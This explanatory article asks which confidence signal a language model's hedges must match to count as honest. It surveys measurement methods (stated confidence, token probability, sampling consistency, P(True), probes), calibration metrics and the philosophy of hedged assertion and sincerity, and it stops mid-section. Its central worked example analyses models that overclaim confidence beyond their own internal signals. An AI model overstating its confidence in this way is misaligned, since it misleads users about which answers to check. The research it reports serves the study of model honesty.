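# Which confidence signal a language model's hedged assertions must match to count as honest

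## Confidence signals and the gaps between them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They can also express confidence in an answer with a number ("90% sure") or a hedge, a word or phrase such as "probably" or "I think" that weakens commitment to a claim. Users rely on these expressions to decide which answers to check. Researchers can measure a model's confidence in the same answer in several other ways, and the results often differ from the expressed confidence and from one another.

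In an invented example, a user asks when a small bridge opened, and a model replies, "1931. I'm 90% sure." Engineers with full access to the model then measure its confidence in four other ways. The model is right 60% of the time on questions of this kind.

| Measure | Value for "1931" | What the value is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | The answer being correct, on the face of the reply |
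| Token confidence | 0.73 | Roughly, the model producing this string of tokens |
| Sampling consistency | 0.60 | A fresh answer agreeing with this one |
| P(True) | 0.88 | The model giving "true" as its verdict on the answer |
| Probe | 0.55 | The answer being correct, according to a classifier that reads the model's internal states |

The reply "I'm 90% sure" looks accurate when compared with P(True), but it overstates the model's confidence by 30 points when compared with sampling consistency. Whether it was honest therefore depends on what the 90% had to match. One view is that it must match the model's own uncertainty, but this doesn't settle which of the four internal signals (the measures other than stated confidence) captures that uncertainty. Other views are that it must match the model's accuracy, or what a listener will take from the words.

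### Where the numbers come from

Stated confidence is the confidence a model writes down. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a confidence such as "61%" or "medium". The training labels came from the model's own success rates. If GPT-3 solved 30% of a given kind of subtraction problem, every answer of that kind was labeled 30%. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, showed that chat models could give usable numbers without special training if a prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

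Hedges must also be translated into numbers. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a fixed list of phrases running from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and translated each phrase in two ways. One used a survey in which 123 people gave the probability they took each phrase to convey. The other used the share of answers the model got right when it chose that phrase on a separate set of questions. A prompt can also fix the translation in advance, as in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where the instructions define "highly likely" as 0.8 to 0.9. The format of the request matters too. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it answered with a number.

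Token confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token as it writes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left(\prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})\right)^{1/L}$$

Here $x$ is the text before the answer and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the answer's tokens. Suppose the model writes "1931" as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.98 and "31" with probability 0.55. Their product, 0.54, is the probability of the whole string. The geometric mean is the square root of that, 0.73. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low merely because they have more tokens, but the result is no longer an exact probability.

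Even the unrooted product of token probabilities measures only the probability of one wording, and a claim can be worded in many ways. The probability is split among "1931", "In 1931" and "It opened in 1931", so each may score low even when the model always gives the same year. This was a large part of why Lin, Hilton and Evans turned to stated confidence. Token probabilities are also hard to use in practice because most deployed models do not expose them, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

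Sampling consistency gets round both problems. The experimenter asks the same question repeatedly, with the randomness of generation switched on, and counts how often the new answers agree with the original. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 extra answers per question and had another language model judge whether each one contradicted the original assertion $A$:

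$$c_{\text{sample}}(A) = \frac{k - m}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of new answers and $m$ is how many of them contradict $A$. If 8 of the 20 new answers name another year, the score is 12/20, or 0.60. The judge compares meanings, so "May 1931" does not count as contradicting "1931".

The score estimates how likely the model is to give a compatible answer next time, not how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it 20 times out of 20. Agreement can also be low when every answer is correct. For example, the arithmetic test of Lin, Hilton and Evans includes a request for any prime number below 208, and a model that can name dozens of primes may give a different one at each attempt. Yona, Aharoni and Geva restricted their tests to questions with a single correct answer.

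P(True) asks the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. The model first answers a question. It then receives the question again, together with its proposed answer and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the experimenters read off the probability of "(A)":

$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{"(A)"} \mid \text{question, proposed answer, options})$$

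Because the verdict is a single short label, different wordings of the answer no longer split the probability. But it is still a token probability, and it estimates correctness only as well as the model can judge its own work. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and tracked accuracy poorly. Adding examples helped. At least for short answers, it also helped to show the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them.

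A probe bypasses the output altogether. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$c_{\text{probe}} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Researchers usually collect many of the model's answers, mark each one right or wrong, and fit the weights to predict the mark. The output is then an estimate of the probability of correctness, made by a classifier that has learned from an answer key.

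A probe's training labels determine what it measures. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained their probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, so the probes forecast consistency rather than truth. Kadavath and colleagues had built an early relative of the correctness probe called P(IK), for "I know", an extra output that predicted, before the model answered, whether it would get a question right. They retrained the whole model along with this output, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged.

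Probes can predict correctness better than stated confidence does, as they did in all three domains tested in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Some of that success may come from recognizing hard questions, which is enough to do well when the test mixes easy and hard ones. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore also compares right and wrong answers to the same question, and finds that hidden states still separate the two.

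### Calibration and discrimination

We can test any of these scores against a record of right and wrong answers. A score $c$ is calibrated if it matches accuracy over many answers, so that 70% of the claims scored at 70% are right. Formally, $\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c = p) = p$ for every value $p$ that $c$ takes. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so checking when the bridge opened can show whether 1931 was correct, but not whether 90% was the right confidence.

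The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the number of answers $n_b$ the bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on 50 of them and 0.6 on the other 50. It gets 35 of the 0.9 answers right (70%) and 30 of the 0.6 answers right (60%). The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, so ECE values from different papers are only loosely comparable.

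Discrimination is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. The 100 answers above include 65 right and 35 wrong, which makes 2,275 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 700 of these pairs and ties in 1,125, so the AUROC is 0.55, barely better than chance.

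The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong answer at 0.9 adds 0.81. The 100 answers average 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 a model would get by writing 0.5 every time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to split this score: a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling easy cases from hard ones (called resolution), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Here the parts are 0.020, 0.0025 and 0.2275. Nearly all of the score comes from the questions being difficult for the model, and the model's ability to tell which ones are difficult barely changes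 it.

Low calibration error is easy to achieve on its own. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair of right and wrong answers is tied, and its Brier score is 0.24. A user who sees "60%" after every answer can't use it to decide which answers to check.

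Choosing a confidence signal by expected calibration error (ECE) alone can favor the less informative one. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions put to small open models. After calibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068). But it had about half the resolution and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147), because its values clustered near the average accuracy of 28%.

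When a confidence score distinguishes only moderately well between correct and incorrect answers, using it to reduce errors can mean withholding many correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a well-calibrated score with the same AUROC could cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% only if the model withheld 52% of its correct answers.

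### Three gaps

With these measures in hand, the disagreement over the bridge splits into three.

A difference between a model's stated confidence and an internal signal is a reporting gap. The model may overstate its confidence, writing "90%" where the signal gives 0.6, or understate it, hedging an answer that it repeats on every attempt. Researchers measure this gap for each claim and call agreement between the stated confidence and the signal "faithfulness".

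The gap between an internal signal and accuracy does not depend on what the model writes about its confidence. If a model repeats its answer 95% of the time on questions it gets right 60% of the time, its consistency overstates its accuracy.

The gap between stated confidence and what a reader infers comes from language. Yona, Aharoni and Geva use "decisiveness" for the probability a reader would give the claim based only on the response's wording. Hedges are much easier to misread than numbers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, assembled human ratings of 115 uncertainty phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They also estimated the confidence each phrase represented when a model used it, by fitting values to the correctness of the model's answers. The human and model values differed substantially. For instance, models often used "possible"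 for answers with much less uncertainty than people take the word to mean.

An answer without a hedge also signals confidence, since a reader who sees only "1931" will assume the model is sure. When Yona, Aharoni and Geva gave five models ordinary questions with no instruction about uncertainty, none hedged at all, although repeated sampling showed real uncertainty in many of the answers.

The reporting gap and the language gap are hard to separate for hedges, because a hedge has no numerical value until someone assigns it a probability. Suppose readers take "possible" to mean a 40% chance, while a model uses it for answers it repeats 80% of the time. The hedge understates the model's confidence by 40 percentage points if its value comes from the readers' interpretation, but matches that confidence exactly if its value comes from the model's own usage.

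### Overclaiming and miscalibration

Numerical statements avoid the dictionary problem and show most clearly why the reporting gap matters for honesty. For example, two models might each write "90%" on a large set of questions and get 60% of them right.

| | Stated | Internal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent overclaiming | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Miscalibration, faithfully reported | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

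Someone who sees only the answers and the answer key cannot tell these models apart. Their stated confidence has the same ECE, 0.3, and misleads users equally. However, the overclaiming model had an accurate internal signal that its output didn't match, while the miscalibrated model's output matched an internal signal that was wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias call the second kind of error an "honest mistake" and hold that only more knowledge will remove it. The overclaiming model would be well calibrated without more knowledge if it reported the 0.6.

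The word "apparent" is there because calling a mismatch overclaiming assumes that the chosen signal is the model's confidence. If the signal is only a statistic that tracks accuracy, a mismatch shows that the model could have given a better number, which is a weaker criticism than saying it misreported its own state.

In a third combination, stated confidence is 0.6, internal confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.6. The stated confidence is calibrated but not faithful, so the user gets a reliable number that does not reflect the internal signal. Lin, Hilton and Evans noted early on that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's "beliefs", and they counted this as a kind of dishonesty. A standard that requires only that stated confidence match accuracy would allow it.

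The reply about the bridge fits more than one of these patterns, depending on which signal counts as the model's confidence. If that signal is sampling consistency, and the same values hold across similar questions, the model is overclaiming, because its sampling consistency and its accuracy are both 0.60. If the signal is P(True), the reply reports the model's confidence almost faithfully, but that confidence is far too high.

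## What a speaker commits to by hedging

Philosophers of language have asked what people commit to when they hedge. Suppose someone asks a local historian when the bridge opened. The historian could say "It opened in 1931", "It probably opened in 1931" or "I'm 90% sure it opened in 1931". What the historian commits to by hedging depends partly on what the plain reply would commit them to.

### Plain assertion

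In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle held that an assertion expresses a belief, so a speaker must believe what they assert to be sincere. This requirement is the assertion's sincerity condition. A historian who believes a bridge opened in 1931 and says so is sincere even if it opened in 1933. Marsili, in *Lying and Certainty*, describes insincerity more generally as a mismatch between a speaker's state of mind and the one their words express.

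Many philosophers think proper assertion requires more than belief. Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one must assert a claim only if one knows it. The historian with the false belief is sincere but still breaks this rule, because nobody can know a falsehood.

*Hedged Assertion*, by Benton and van Elswyk, reviews the linguistic evidence for the knowledge norm. "The bridge opened in 1931, but I don't know that it did" could easily be true, yet it sounds like a contradiction. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean, after G. E. Moore. The knowledge norm explains the clash, because a speaker who asserts the first half represents themselves as knowing it, then denies knowing it in the second half. On Williamson's account, someone who asserts something represents themselves as having the authority to assert it, just as someone who gives an order represents themselves as having the authority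 to give it. The authority to assert something consists in knowing it.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that people properly assert things they neither know nor feel confident about. In one example, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. If someone asks what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an ordinary answer. In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. "It'll be Claire" is a fair answer when someone asks who will win, although its probability is only 1/4. A claim can also be improbable when each part of it is nearly certain. A host with 98 guests, each independently 99% likely to come, can say that 98 people will be there, although the chance of that is 37%.

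Mandelkern and Dorst also look at how people ask for assertions and report them. "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to get the plain answer "Joe will win". Someone who hears that answer can report that the speaker thinks Joe will win, but can't report from the answer alone that the speaker is certain of it. They conclude that people should say the strongest thing they believe about the question at hand, and that belief is itself weak. On their view, a person believes something if their best guess entails it, and a good guess trades accuracy against informativeness. For example, "He'll bring something" is almost certainly true but gives very little information.

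A defender of the knowledge norm can reply that Liam is only predicting, and that predictions and guesses are separate speech acts with lower standards. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this helps only if something other than their standards separates assertions from guesses, and they know of no such test. "Joe will win" also can't be short for "I think Joe will win", because "I think Joe will win, but I don't know" is fine, whereas "Joe will win, but I don't know" is not.

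That contrast is also the best evidence for the knowledge norm, so they need another explanation of it. They point out that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds wrong too. If a norm of assertion explained all such clashes, it would have to require absolute certainty, and people could then rarely assert even ordinary things, such as where they had parked. They suggest instead that a speaker must act as if certain while making the assertion. This would explain why a quiz contestant can admit to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, then say "The war started in 1760" when the host insists on a guess, but can't combine the two in one sentence. They concede that they don't know why such a rule would exist.

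Defenders of stronger norms reply that the contestant would more naturally say "My guess is 1760", as we should expect if the plain sentence signals knowledge. Vollet (2022), in *Certainty and Assertion*, accepts that assertion requires certainty but holds that what counts as certain varies with context. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, argues that the rule people actually enforce doesn't even require truth.

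Mandelkern and Dorst allow that where accuracy matters much more than informativeness, people may say only what they are certain of. They and defenders of stronger norms could therefore both fault a historian at an archive's inquiry desk who answered "1931" without a hedge, but whose credence in that date (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) was 0.6. In a pub quiz, only defenders of the stronger norms would fault that answer.

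### How a hedge weakens a claim

Benton and van Elswyk ask what level of commitment a hedge weakens, how it does so, and whether the result is still an assertion.

They take the starting level to be knowledge. "Maybe it opened in 1931, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Maybe it opened in 1931, and I know it did" sounds bizarre. Mandelkern and Dorst can explain some of this without a knowledge norm. On their account, "I think" suggests a lack of knowledge because the speaker could have said "I know" but didn't. On both accounts, the hearer learns that the speaker is not claiming to know.

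Benton and van Elswyk argue that a hedge weakens a claim because speakers who present themselves as less well placed to know take on less responsibility for it. This link between self-presentation and responsibility doesn't depend on the knowledge norm. Donald Davidson thought that asserting something represents the speaker as believing it, so on his view a hedge represents the speaker as less confident. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that theories like John MacFarlane's, on which asserting a claim means undertaking to defend it, can explain hedging. These theories treat what speakers reveal about their state of mind as a side effect, so it is puzzling that revealing a weaker state should reduce the commitment.

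Whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion depends on the norm of assertion. Someone who says "It opened in 1931, I guess" and is guessing has done nothing wrong, so the knowledge norm, on which one should assert only what one knows, should not apply to the remark. Defenders of that norm can class the remark as a guess or conjecture instead of an assertion, but they may then need a separate speech act for every degree of epistemic strength. Rachel McKinnon's norm, which asks only for supportive reasons in a suitable context, covers hedged and plain statements alike. Benton and van Elswyk object that this makes it unclear why anyone would hedge. The classification matters for lying if only assertions can be lies, but a guess can be insincere either way.

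*Hedging in discourse* sets out van Elswyk's positional theory, in which a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows its content. A hedge overrides that signal and indicates a weaker position, which can be someone else's. For example, a speaker who says "Theresa said it opened in 1931" gives an answer without indicating their own confidence in it.

The same words can hedge in one conversation and not in another. If the question is which plant wilted, someone can reply, "I don't know. But probably the monstera wilted." The answer is that the monstera wilted, and "probably" weakens it. If the question is which plant *probably* wilted, that reply no longer makes sense, because the likelihood is now part of the answer and the speaker has denied knowing what they go on to assert. Van Elswyk holds that a term hedges only if it indicates a position weaker than knowledge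 and the claim without the term is what connects to the earlier conversation. The second question also contains "probably", which is hard to explain on an older view that the word marks the force of the whole speech act.

The theory extends to "I'm 90% sure". When a speaker is asked "When did the bridge open?" and replies "1931, I'm 90% sure", the phrase hedges the date. When the question is "How sure are you?", the number is the answer, and by default the speaker signals that they know how sure they are. A model that adds "probably" unprompted is hedging its answer, while a model prompted for a confidence score is answering a question about how sure it is.

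### What the hearer may believe and the speaker answers for

In *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk proposes replacing the knowledge norm with a "positional norm", under which speakers may use a declarative sentence only if they are in the epistemic position it signals. A plain "p" requires knowing p, "p, I think" requires thinking p, and "probably p" requires p to be probable for the speaker.

Without hedges, someone who didn't know an answer would have to stay silent or pass off a weaker opinion as knowledge. Hedges let speakers share such an opinion while warning hearers that it isn't knowledge. Van Elswyk argues that this is why hedging persists, and rejects the idea that it exists to protect speakers' reputations or reduce their responsibility. Hearers would have no reason to go along with a practice that did only that, because they would gain nothing from it.

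A hearer relying only on a speaker's testimony is entitled to a position no stronger than the one the speaker signals. If the historian says "Probably 1931", the hearer may think 1931 more likely than not, but may not treat the date as established. If the hearer then tells a friend without hedging that the bridge opened in 1931, and the friend asks how they know, the hearer can't refer the friend to the historian, who never claimed to know.

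By saying "Probably 1931", the historian commits to being in the position that "probably" signals, not to the date being right. It would be out of place to ask "How do you know?", but "Why is that probable?" is a fair question, and the historian should have an answer. The historian may have done nothing wrong if the bridge opened in 1933, but broke the norm if they saw 1931 as a bare possibility, even if that date is right.

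The positional norm forbids signaling a stronger position than one has, but it allows signaling a weaker one. Knowing something includes thinking it, so a historian who knows the date can say "1931, I think" without breaking the norm. This may still mislead, because hearers will infer that the historian doesn't know. Van Elswyk notes that such hedging benefits the speaker strategically but deprives hearers of grounds for a firmer belief.

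Speakers may express less confidence than they have only if the stronger position includes the weaker one. Numbers work this way only when they mean "at least". A historian whose credence in the date 1931 is 0.95 also finds that date probable, but is not 70% sure of it if "70%" means exactly 70%. An exact number can therefore break the norm by being too low as well as too high.

### What "probably" means

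Philosophers disagree about whether "might" and "probably" describe evidence or express the speaker's credence. On truth-conditional accounts, the standard approach, they describe a body of evidence. "It might be 1931" is true if the evidence does not rule out that the bridge opened in 1931. "It is probably 1931" is true if the evidence makes 1931 more likely than not, and "It is 70% likely to be 1931" is true if the evidence makes the probability 70%. On these accounts, a speaker who sincerely says any of these has a belief about the evidence.

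A difficulty for these accounts is whose evidence the sentence describes. Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, gives the example of Eric, who has noted the color of his son Liem's shirt on 800 consecutive days. It was green on 500 of them. Before seeing Liem today, Eric says it is almost certain that Liem is probably wearing green. A listener who has just seen Liem in red can object that it's false that he is probably wearing green. The objection is misplaced if Eric meant only his own evidence, but if he meant evidence that included the listener's, he wasn't justified in making the claim.

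Seth Yalcin's argument from supposition is a different objection to the view that "it might be raining" means only that the speaker's evidence leaves rain open. We can easily suppose that it is raining and that we don't know it, but "Suppose it is not raining and it might be raining" is much harder to make sense of. If the view were right, the two should be equally easy. *Weak Assertion* uses the same contrast to show that the usual explanation of Moorean sentences doesn't apply to "might", because that explanation relies on what a speaker conveys by asserting something, and supposing is not asserting.

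Yalcin's alternative is a form of expressivism. Someone who says "probably p" expresses a state of mind in which p is likely, without describing that state or the evidence for it. In Eric Swanson's related constraint semantics, the meaning of "probably p" is a constraint on credences, such as having a credence in p above 0.5, and a speaker who says it recommends that hearers meet that constraint. On both accounts, giving reasons for "It's probably raining" means giving reasons to expect rain, rather than evidence about the speaker's state of mind.

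Moss builds the probability into what the speaker asserts. Most theories treat the content of a sentence as a set of possible worlds, the ones in which it is true. Moss uses sets of probability measures, each of which assigns a probability to every claim. In the simplest case:

$$\text{probably } p:\ \{m : m(p) > 0.5\} \qquad\qquad p \text{ is 70\% likely}:\ \{m : m(p) = 0.7\}$$

Believing the first content means having credences in the first set, so one's credence in p is above 0.5. It does not require any belief about one's credences.

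Moss's theory is also meant to explain stacked hedges, which Yalcin's original account barely addresses. Liem's friend Madeleine has noted his shirt on only 8 days, and it was green on 5. She and Eric both have a credence of 0.625 that he is wearing green today. But Eric can say that Liem is "definitely likely" to be wearing green, while Madeleine does better to say that it "might be probable". According to Moss, the outer word reflects how much evidence a speaker has and how well their credence would hold up against further evidence. A credence of 0.625 therefore doesn't settle which hedge is appropriate.

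### Three sentences and their sincerity conditions

Under Searle's condition, a sincere speaker who hedges believes the content they assert, or is in the state they express. In the table, $Cr(p)$ is the speaker's credence in p. These theories mainly concern words such as "probably", so the column for "I'm 70% sure" extends them.

| Account | "I'm 70% sure that p" | "Probably p" | "The evidence makes p likely" |
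|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-conditional | The speaker believes that $Cr(p) = 0.7$ | The speaker believes that the relevant evidence makes p likely | The speaker believes that the evidence makes p likely |
| Expressivist or constraint | $Cr(p) = 0.7$, if the phrase works as a hedge | $Cr(p) > 0.5$ | The speaker believes that the evidence makes p likely |
| Moss's probabilistic contents | $Cr(p) = 0.7$, if the phrase gives p a probability | $Cr(p) > 0.5$ | The speaker believes that the evidence makes p likely |

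The last column is the same in every row because the sentence explicitly mentions the evidence. A historian could sincerely say that the records make 1931 likely while privately distrusting them.

Expressivism and Moss's theory require the same credence for "probably p" but allow different norms for saying it. If speakers can believe a probabilistic content, they may also be able to know it. Van Elswyk notes that Daniel Greco, drawing on Moss's later work on probabilistic knowledge, has suggested a norm that requires such knowledge for hedged statements. Under that norm, a historian who found 1931 probable on a whim could be sincere and still have no right to say so.

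"I'm 70% sure" is the hardest of the three to classify, because it has the grammar of a report about the speaker but is often used as a hedge. To say it sincerely as a report, the speaker must believe that their credence is 70%, while to say it sincerely as a hedge, they must have that credence. Speakers who meet one requirement usually meet the other, since people who are 70% sure of something tend to think that they are.

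### Degrees of insincerity

If belief comes in degrees, it is unclear how little a speaker must believe a plain assertion for it to be a lie. Marsili imagines a political leader, George, who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If George's credence in this is 0.25, he is lying, even though he isn't certain the claim is false. If it is 0.75, he exaggerates his confidence but doesn't lie. Marsili counts an assertion as insincere when the speaker is more confident that it is false than that it is true. This leaves out the speaker who has no opinion and doesn't care, whom philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, call a bullshitter.

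For hedged statements, Marsili compares the speaker's credence with the credence the words express. Suppose George's credence that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction is 0.75. "Certainly Iraq has weapons of mass destruction" expresses a credence of 1, and "Perhaps Iraq has weapons of mass destruction" about 0.5. Each differs from George's credence by 0.25, yet the first seems more insincere. Marsili attributes this to how firmly each word commits the speaker to the claim, since breaking a firmer commitment is worse. A weak hedge may commit the speaker too little for the statement to be a lie. Someone who says "Perhaps Plato will quit smoking tomorrow" while certain that he won't misleads the hearer but, for Marsili, doesn't lie.

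*Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of a lie as the degree of assertion minus the degree of belief. If "I'm 90% sure" counts as assertion to degree 0.9, a speaker with a credence of 0.6 lies to degree 0.3. Unless we take the absolute value, an understatement gets a negative score and so would not be a lie. That fits the judgment that overstating confidence is worse than understating it, but it leaves out the harm a deliberate understatement can do to a hearer who needs to know how confident the speaker is.

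A graded measure also avoids an odd result of reading every confidence phrase as a report of the speaker's credence. Marsili considers someone who says "certainly p" with a credence of 0.9. If the phrase means "I am certain that p", the speaker knowingly says something false, just as they would with a credence of 0.1. So does someone who says "I'm 70% sure" while knowing their credence is 0.69, if the number is exact. But the gap between that speaker's stated and actual credence is only 0.01, which hardly anyone would call dishonest.

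### A speaker who is wrong about their own credence

A historian says, "I'm 90% sure it opened in 1931", and believes she is that sure. Yet she turns down a bet that would win her £3 if she is right and lose her £7 if she is wrong, which anyone 90% sure should expect to profit from. She also checks the date before printing it, which she never does with dates she is sure of. Suppose this behaviour reveals her real credence, and it is 0.6.

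If her sentence is a report about herself, it is sincere but false. She is mistaken about her own mind, even though the bridge may well have opened in 1931.

If her sentence is a hedge, it expresses a credence of 0.9 that she doesn't have, so it fails the sincerity condition in the table. But calling her insincere seems wrong, because she isn't trying to misrepresent anything. Marsili requires a liar to meet the insincerity condition knowingly, which excludes speakers who are mistaken about their own beliefs. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020), in *Lying, more or less*, likewise make the intent to deceive part of what they call partial lying. She isn't lying on either approach. She does break van Elswyk's positional norm, though with a good excuse, and a hearer who adopts her 90% will be more confident than she is.

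Her wording affects how much her mistake about her own credence matters. "Probably 1931" would have been correct whether her credence was 0.6 or 0.9, so the mistake would have done no harm. Whether she could correctly say "The evidence makes 1931 likely" would have depended on her view of the records.

Now suppose that she wants to seem modest. She still believes that she is 90% sure but says "I'm 60% sure", and her real credence happens to be 0.6. Her statement is insincere but true if we read it as a report, and it meets the condition by luck if we read it as a hedge. It would be strange to call her sincere when she tried to misrepresent her confidence and failed only because she was wrong about it.

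The two versions suggest that matching one's credence is neither necessary nor sufficient for sincerity, at least for speakers who have beliefs about their credences. Insincerity is better understood as expressing a confidence that differs from what the speaker believes her credence to be. On this account, the first historian gives an inaccurate hedge because she is mistaken about her own credence, while the second gives an accurate hedge but is insincere. This distinction requires both a credence and a belief about it. If a speaker has only a credence, a mismatch could show that the words were inaccurate, but not that the speaker meant to misrepresent anything.

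### What each condition demands of a speaker

To express a credence sincerely, a speaker must have a credence and use words that fit it. This doesn't require self-examination, since a child can say "maybe" when unsure without having any opinion about degrees of belief. To test whether the words fit, we need evidence of the credence other than the words, such as the bets a person accepts or the dates they stop to check.

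Sincerely reporting a credence also requires a belief about what that credence is. The historian's betting reveals how confident she is, but not how confident she thinks she is, so it doesn't show whether she is sincere in this sense. We would need to know whether she had noticed her own hesitation and said "90%" anyway.

A speaker who makes a claim about the evidence needs a view of what the evidence supports. An archive clerk could work out that records of a certain kind are right 70% of the time and sincerely say that they give 1931 a 70% probability, without forming a personal credence about the bridge. To check the clerk's sincerity, we would ask what the clerk thinks the records show. Whether a language model has a credence, a belief about its credence or a view of the evidence is a separate question. If it has none of these, its hedges could still be accurate or inaccurate, but they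 could not be sincere or insincere.

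## The view that stated confidence must match the model's own uncertainty

Some AI researchers hold that a language model's hedge is honest if it matches the model's own uncertainty about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. They look for that uncertainty by checking whether the model repeats its answer when asked again. Similarly, a person's sincere "probably" expresses a degree of belief that we can look for in what the person does. Yona, Geva and Matias, who make the fullest case for this view, call the match "faithful uncertainty" and describe it as a form of honesty.

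### The case for faithful uncertainty

Their argument starts from hallucinations, the false statements that models often make in an authoritative tone. If every error counts as a hallucination, a model can avoid hallucinating only by refusing to answer whenever it might be wrong, which means withholding many correct answers. A model that is better at telling its correct answers from its errors withholds fewer, but the gains are slow. The highest AUROC, a measure of this ability, that they found in published work on factual questions was about 0.85. In their simulation, a model at that level would still withhold about 28% of its correct answers to cut errors to 5%. The loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or more, and they doubt that models can reach that level for obscure facts.

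Yona, Geva and Matias propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. A model that is unsure when a bridge opened can then say "I think it was 1931, but I'm not certain". If the date is wrong, the user has received "a hypothesis offered for consideration". They compare this to the way people trust doctors, who are not always right but can distinguish a firm diagnosis from a hunch.

This explains why models should hedge, but not why the hedge should match the model's internal state instead of its accuracy. Their main reason for matching the internal state is that it is more feasible. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to detect that its confidence is, for example, 0.6 and choose words to fit, whereas hedging by accuracy requires information about how well its confidence corresponds to the outside world.

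Yona, Aharoni and Geva had already given two other reasons in 2024. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which makes the hedges useless. Calibration can also require a model to misrepresent its own uncertainty. Suppose a model trained on conspiracy forums has absorbed a falsehood and repeats it every time. To reflect its accuracy, it would have to say something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", even though it shows no uncertainty.

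If that model states the falsehood plainly, Yona, Geva and Matias would call it an honest mistake, because the words match the model's internal confidence. Only better knowledge can correct that confidence. They still classify the statement as a hallucination, because it is a confident error. Since a model can hallucinate honestly on their account, they want developers to keep expanding what models know while also teaching them to express any remaining uncertainty.

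### Scoring a response claim by claim

Yona, Aharoni and Geva turned this idea into a score. A second language model, the judge, first splits a response into separate claims. For example, "The bridge is a steel arch, and it probably opened in 1931" contains two claims.

The judge then rates the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1, based only on its wording. These ratings are meant to match what human readers would infer, but how well they do so has varied a lot. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) inserted hedges into 300 answers and compared the judge's ratings with survey data on how people read the same hedges. Ratings from the 2024 scoring method correlated with the human ratings at only 0.21, while those from *MetaFaith*'s own method correlated at 0.67. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) used a newer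 judge and reported correlations of 0.88 for short answers and 0.63 for longer texts.

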